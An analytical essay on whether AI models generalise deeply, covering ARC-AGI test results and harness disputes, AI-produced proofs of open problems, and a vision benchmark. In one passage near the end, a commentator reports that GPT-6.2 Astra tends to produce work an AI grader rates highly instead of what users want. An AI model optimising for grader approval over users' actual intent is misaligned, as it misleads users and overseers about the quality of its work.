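Gwern's full-scale version would have at least 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, but train on only about 100 million carefully chosen, varied words. If the proposal is right, this network should generalise better than current models and resist the tiny image changes that fool ordinary classifiers.

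Researchers could test this idea more cheaply on arithmetic. They would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, such as sums with long chains of carries, and measure how quickly errors on them fell during training. A network trained in Gwern's way might be worse on average at first, but its errors on the hard problems should fall faster. Small image networks trained this way should also become harder to fool, which most other theories don't predict.

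Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has tried it at anything like full scale. In the strongest related result, Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens in 2025. They did best by combining several large models and using weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. The standard method would have needed about five times as much data to match them. This supports the idea that developers could get more from limited data by using larger networks and discouraging memorisation. But a fivefold reduction in data is tiny compared with a gap of tens of thousands of times, and the experiment didn't test Gwern's alternating learning rates.

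The proposal also explains many things after the fact, including sleep, childhood and savants, and each has other possible explanations. Gwern admits that experiments on memory seem to show that remembering more helps people generalise, which counts against the claim that memorising too much prevents abstraction. A failed test might be only weak evidence against the proposal, because Gwern expects early attempts to look like failures until someone finds the right settings and trains for long enough. The arithmetic test is valuable because it could show an improvement before the network was better overall.

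### Is poor generalisation the central gap?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are a more extreme case of the first student, which would explain why they do so well on tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

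Sutskever argued that evolution may explain why people quickly learn to see and move, but our ancestors didn't do algebra or write programs. If people also learn these recent skills quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. He said he had ideas about what that method might be but couldn't discuss them freely, so others can't check them, just as they can't check Yudkowsky's unpublished theory.

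Karpathy, who spoke to Patel a month earlier, diagnosed the problem differently. He said models lacked several abilities, including continual learning, and expected that adding them would take about a decade. He also thought models remember too much. People's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns, he said, while models can fall back on what they have stored. He would like to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep a small "cognitive core" of methods for solving problems. This is close to Gwern's idea, although Karpathy imagined a core of about a billion parameters and Gwern wants a far larger network.

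Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered perhaps the strongest disagreement in another interview with Patel, in February 2026. He placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, so the number of words a model reads isn't a fair measure of how quickly it learns. He said learning from a prompt falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A prompt of a million tokens would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Amodei thought that learning from prompts, together with broad training, might be enough for most work even if nobody solved continual learning.

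Gwern proposes a cure for inefficient learning, but also thinks that networks often learn about as well as brains when the comparison is fair. One example is EfficientZero, a 2021 program by Weirui Ye and colleagues. It learned 26 Atari games separately, with two hours of play for each, and scored slightly higher than a human tester on the typical game. It had no pretraining, so neural networks don't always need far more practice than people. But Atari games give frequent scores and let a program practise the exact task it will be tested on.

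Amodei's comparison explains why the raw word count is misleading, but it doesn't fully answer Sutskever, because evolution didn't prepare anyone for programming. Sutskever's student, though, has had perhaps 18 years of language, school and solving everyday problems before the first of those 100 hours. The closest equivalent to the student's task would be a trained model learning a programming language that didn't appear anywhere in its training data. Few tests come close to this, because most tasks that people care about are already in the training data in some form. To try to avoid this problem, ARC-AGI-3 gives people and models new games and counts how many actions each needs.

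## How models do on problems unlike their training data

If language models mostly store shallow patterns, they should do much worse than people on problems that no stored pattern fits, and more training should help mainly with problems like those in the training data. If broad training gradually produces deeper methods, results on unfamiliar problems should improve too, though perhaps later than results on familiar ones. Under either view, early models should do badly on unfamiliar problems, so their failures don't show which view is right. Recent models are a better test, especially when we can check whether a gain on one kind of new problem carries over to another.

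### Keeping out memorised answers

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to make every problem new to the solver. In one published puzzle, each input grid has green lines on a black background. In the matching output, every black square that the green lines enclose has turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. After a few such pairs, the solver gets a new grid and has to colour it exactly right. A shallow rule such as "put yellow in the middle of green shapes" would fail on any outline with a gap.

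Chollet designed the first version, ARC-AGI-1, to make memorised answers useless. None of its puzzles requires language or factual knowledge, and the puzzles used for official scoring are secret. But a program could still solve some puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a gap. Together, the entries in a 2020 contest solved about half of the secret puzzles, largely through this kind of search.

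ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the same format but makes blind search harder, because its puzzles combine several rules or use rules that depend on context. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that people with no special training could solve every puzzle. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a search program with no neural network that still solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 per puzzle.

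ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the worked examples with games. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions. It also describes the scoring, which compares the number of moves a model needs on each level with the number a person needed:

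level score = (person's moves ÷ model's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

Each model is compared with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Its score is the person's number of moves divided by the model's, squared. If the person needed 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes a model more heavily for trying everything until something works. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

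The ARC Prize Foundation planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many moves as the person. Under that limit, a model would earn at least 4% on any level it finished, so a total score of 0.5% would mean that the finished levels made up at most an eighth of the total weight. The models that got such scores failed to finish most of the levels, so slow play alone doesn't explain their results.

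### Scores since March 2026

Models have come close to the maximum score on both grid tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. After o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, ARC Prize told readers in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 solved 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

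The contest entries improved almost as much, although they had to run offline with limited computing power. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, according to Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI, according to a press release from the Fields Model Initiative, the Austrian group that supported her (*Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 2026).

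Scores on the games depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model and month in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
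|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

In March these results fitted the view that models are broad but shallow. Models that could write long programs couldn't finish games that ordinary people worked out for themselves. By September models had improved, and the same test was much harder to use as evidence for that view. People who held the other view had expected this kind of improvement, although nobody had used that view to predict that it would take six months. The results also don't show that wider pretraining caused the improvement, because developers were also training models by reinforcement learning.

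The results don't contradict Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning would fail to carry over to areas where answers are hard to verify, because a computer can tell immediately whether a player has completed a level.

Skill at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 also didn't carry over very well to the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, ARC Prize listed Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. A person who can infer the rule of a difficult grid puzzle can usually work out a simple game too. These models seem to have learned something narrower, as the broad-but-shallow view predicts. But the games also require exploration and a good memory over many moves, so a model could be good at finding rules and still fail because it lacks those other skills.

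### Does the harness reveal ability or supply it?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. They looked at how it played and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* in July 2026.

They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

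OpenAI changed both features. One setting kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material that the harness would otherwise have deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much as before.

News reports compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. This comparison doesn't show which model was the better player, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones even with the official harness.

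A harness can supply ability. According to The Decoder, when researchers wrote one by hand for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its skill at the first game came from the instructions people had written. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, so they can't have given GPT-5.6 Sol any of the rules.

Keeping a model's reasoning from one move to the next does give it memory, but the people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and they would have played much worse otherwise. A model that keeps its reasoning is therefore closer to their situation. The Standard harness tests more narrowly how well a model can continue from its own notes.

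GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower in the Standard harness, where it had only its notes, than in the other harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points lower. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness is unlike their training. A very general learner would notice this and start writing fuller notes. Astra only partly did this, which is still a modest sign of the brittleness that the broad-but-shallow view predicts.

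Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer could use, as long as the tester reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal if each uses its own settings. People also disputed whether the earlier comparison had been equal, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

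Results from other harnesses suggest that giving a model access to its past matters more than how OpenAI does it. Faisal describes a method by Alexis Fox and her co-authors that won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award. It gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, which the model can search by writing code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for a general harness that also keeps its history in an outside log, though the software maker is reporting on its own product.

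Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and an early entry from the team used an open model with 27 billion parameters. The team told ARC Prize that its handmade tools hurt the results, and that the gains came from better underlying models and from showing them the games as images. This is some evidence that the ability is in the network, and that good software around it mostly avoids interfering.

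### Moves, thinking and money

ARC-AGI-3 measures sample efficiency fairly directly, since each move is a small piece of experience with a new game. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, in a run with the Provider Adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact numbers may have changed.

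This result is hard to explain if a model needs thousands of examples of something to become good at it. But the result doesn't show that Astra learns from less experience overall, because Astra started each game with everything it had learned in training, all of which would lower its score on Chollet's ratio.

People and models also differ in how much they deliberate before acting. Someone who plays a new game for fun will press a button to see what happens, since a wasted move does no harm. A model can write thousands of words before it presses anything. Scoring by the number of moves favors the model's approach, so Astra's advantage may come partly from deliberating more than people do.

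At least one person solved each game, but not everyone solved all of them efficiently. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, the same score a player would get by finishing every level with about 44% more moves than the baseline.

Astra cost less to run when it reasoned more. With the Standard harness and a medium level of reasoning, it scored 38.6% at a cost of $48,090. At the highest level, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, because it needed fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. With the Provider Adapter, the 99.9% run cost $18,817. A computer that repeatedly tried random moves would be expected to need more attempts, and so more money, to score higher.

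This is still expensive for games that people play without training. But costs on the grid puzzles have fallen quickly since o3's very costly run in 2024. The winning entry in the 2025 contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 cost 20 cents per puzzle, although it solved only 24% of them.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping test puzzles secret does not prevent a model from training on similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grid puzzles in late 2025, the model's reasoning translated the numbers in the grids into the right colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had apparently seen enough ARC puzzles in training to recognise the format. Even if it had never seen the test puzzles themselves, they were less new to it than Chollet had intended.

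Specialised practice can earn a model a fairly good score on these tests without the breadth of a large language model. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with only 76 million parameters, far too few for that breadth.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the company could have trained the model on similar games and rewarded it for exploring, finding rules and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3, and there is no evidence that the company used the actual test games.

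If Opus 5 had become generally better at unfamiliar games, it should also have improved on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles. It scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common game mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

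Ning says this pattern fits training on genre-specific data. Ruthenis would also expect it from a model that fills the slots of modules it already has. The puzzle with the unusual combination separates the two views better than the overall scores do, because a model that had learned a deep method for working games out should have coped with it. But this is one puzzle from one test of a model that scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, and a model that scores above 90% could do better on it.

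The models' own reasoning suggests otherwise. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the state and plan its moves. Opus 5 had earlier translated a game into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Such a set of rules is a world model, much like Beth's map of the town, and the system built it while playing.

What a model writes isn't always how it gets its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition showed. But Astra's notation seems to have helped, since Astra went on to finish the levels in few moves. Astra may well have learned to write such notation by practicing on similar games. If so, it learned a reusable method, which the second view says wide training can teach. It is still unknown how far that method extends beyond games on a grid.

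### Proofs of open problems

The solution to an unsolved mathematical problem cannot be in a model's training data, so open problems are a useful test of whether models can do something new. However, the methods needed to solve them may still be in the data.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines can't be split in two by removing a single line, one can choose a set of loops in it that together pass along each line exactly twice. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

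On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains it with two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

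permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10^18. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, even though the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. The conjecture implies that no such shortcut exists.

OpenAI published nine more papers the next day. In one, it claims to have settled how fast two large tables of numbers can be multiplied. With the school method, doubling the number of rows and columns makes the work take about eight times as long. OpenAI claims that with the best possible method, it takes only about 4.8 times as long.

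These proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, so a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, since an error in a definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one. When Root.cz reported the proofs, nobody had yet documented a full review by independent mathematicians.

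It is less clear whether the methods were new. Root.cz notes that several of the results share a framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers in any number of dimensions, and takes this as a sign that AI is creating new general tools as well as solving individual problems. But mathematicians had been using geometry to try to prove VP ≠ VNP since about 2001, and had studied matrix multiplication through tensors for even longer. The framework may be an extension of existing ideas, as most new mathematics is.

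Proofs alone can't show which of the two views is right, because Yudkowsky had allowed that even a shallow system might prove the Riemann hypothesis. They count more against Ruthenis's predictions. He said that AI "solving" mathematics could undo his other predictions, and although a few famous proofs might not meet that standard, they are far from what he expected of language models.

We could learn more from the common framework than from the proofs. A system that searched through millions of shallow ideas would be more likely to produce an unrelated argument for each theorem. A method that works for both the permanent and matrix multiplication fits the definition of a deep pattern. If experts confirm that the models found this framework themselves, it will be good evidence for depth, at least in mathematics.

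The Riemann proof shows how hard it is to judge from the outside how deeply a model understands a problem. Its first Lean version had 17.4 million lines, which looks like the output of the enormous search Yudkowsky had imagined. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A shorter proof is often a sign of better understanding, but length also depends on how much each line leaves to Lean's automatic tools and existing libraries, so neither number measures how abstractly Claude understood the problem.

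ARC Prize is planning its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around this question. According to Faisal, it is due in early 2027 and will test for what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

### Work that no program can check

In most research, no program can check whether an answer is right. Yudkowsky listed this among the differences between science and mathematics, and he expected shallow systems to have more trouble with science. The view that breadth becomes depth could also explain weaker results in research, since papers show little of how scientists choose between ideas, and reinforcement learning can't easily reward that choice. The two views have different implications for the longer run. If models keep getting better at mathematics and programming for several more years but still can't produce research that experts accept, the view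 that breadth becomes depth will be harder to defend.

The same difficulty arises in everyday use, because a program often can't check whether a model did what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants. He adds that it seems very good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

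Few people who can do advanced mathematics would find ordinary requests so difficult. This unevenness resembles Ruthenis's picture of abilities as scattered points. One would also expect it if developers had rewarded the model much more precisely for solving problems than for understanding people. Mowshowitz bases his judgement largely on users' impressions, and he notes that some users like the model.

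### What people notice at a glance

Current models do far worse than people at understanding some everyday scenes. The research group Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian built a test of this, Humanity's Sixth Sense, from 288 pictures and 234 video clips. iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes questions about whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars, who in a room has unspoken authority, and what somebody is about to do.

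People got 93.1% right, while the best of the 25 models in the first round, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and the median was 30.9%. Scale Labs has since ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, but the margin of error is about four points for each model, so the two are effectively tied.

The developers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision and 5% to reasoning. Typically, the model had missed a visual cue. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes made the answers worse. Letting a model look at enlarged parts of a picture made little difference.

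The broad-but-shallow view predicts a gap like this, since people rarely write down how they judge a parking space or recognise who is in charge. The other view is compatible with the same explanation, since models have had much less practice with this kind of scene than with text. If most of the errors are visual, they are also weak evidence about whether models can reason, because a model that missed the decisive cue had nothing useful to reason about.

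Seeing and understanding are harder to separate than those percentages suggest. A person notices that everyone at a table glances at one woman before answering, because the person knows what such glances mean. A model could represent every face accurately and still overlook the glances because it hadn't learned that they mattered. The developers would probably count that as a visual error, although the missing knowledge is about people.

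Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the glances in words, as they did with the transparent bag of popcorn. If a model then correctly identifies who has authority, it can interpret the glances but failed to detect them visually. If it still picks the wrong person, better vision alone won't fix the error.
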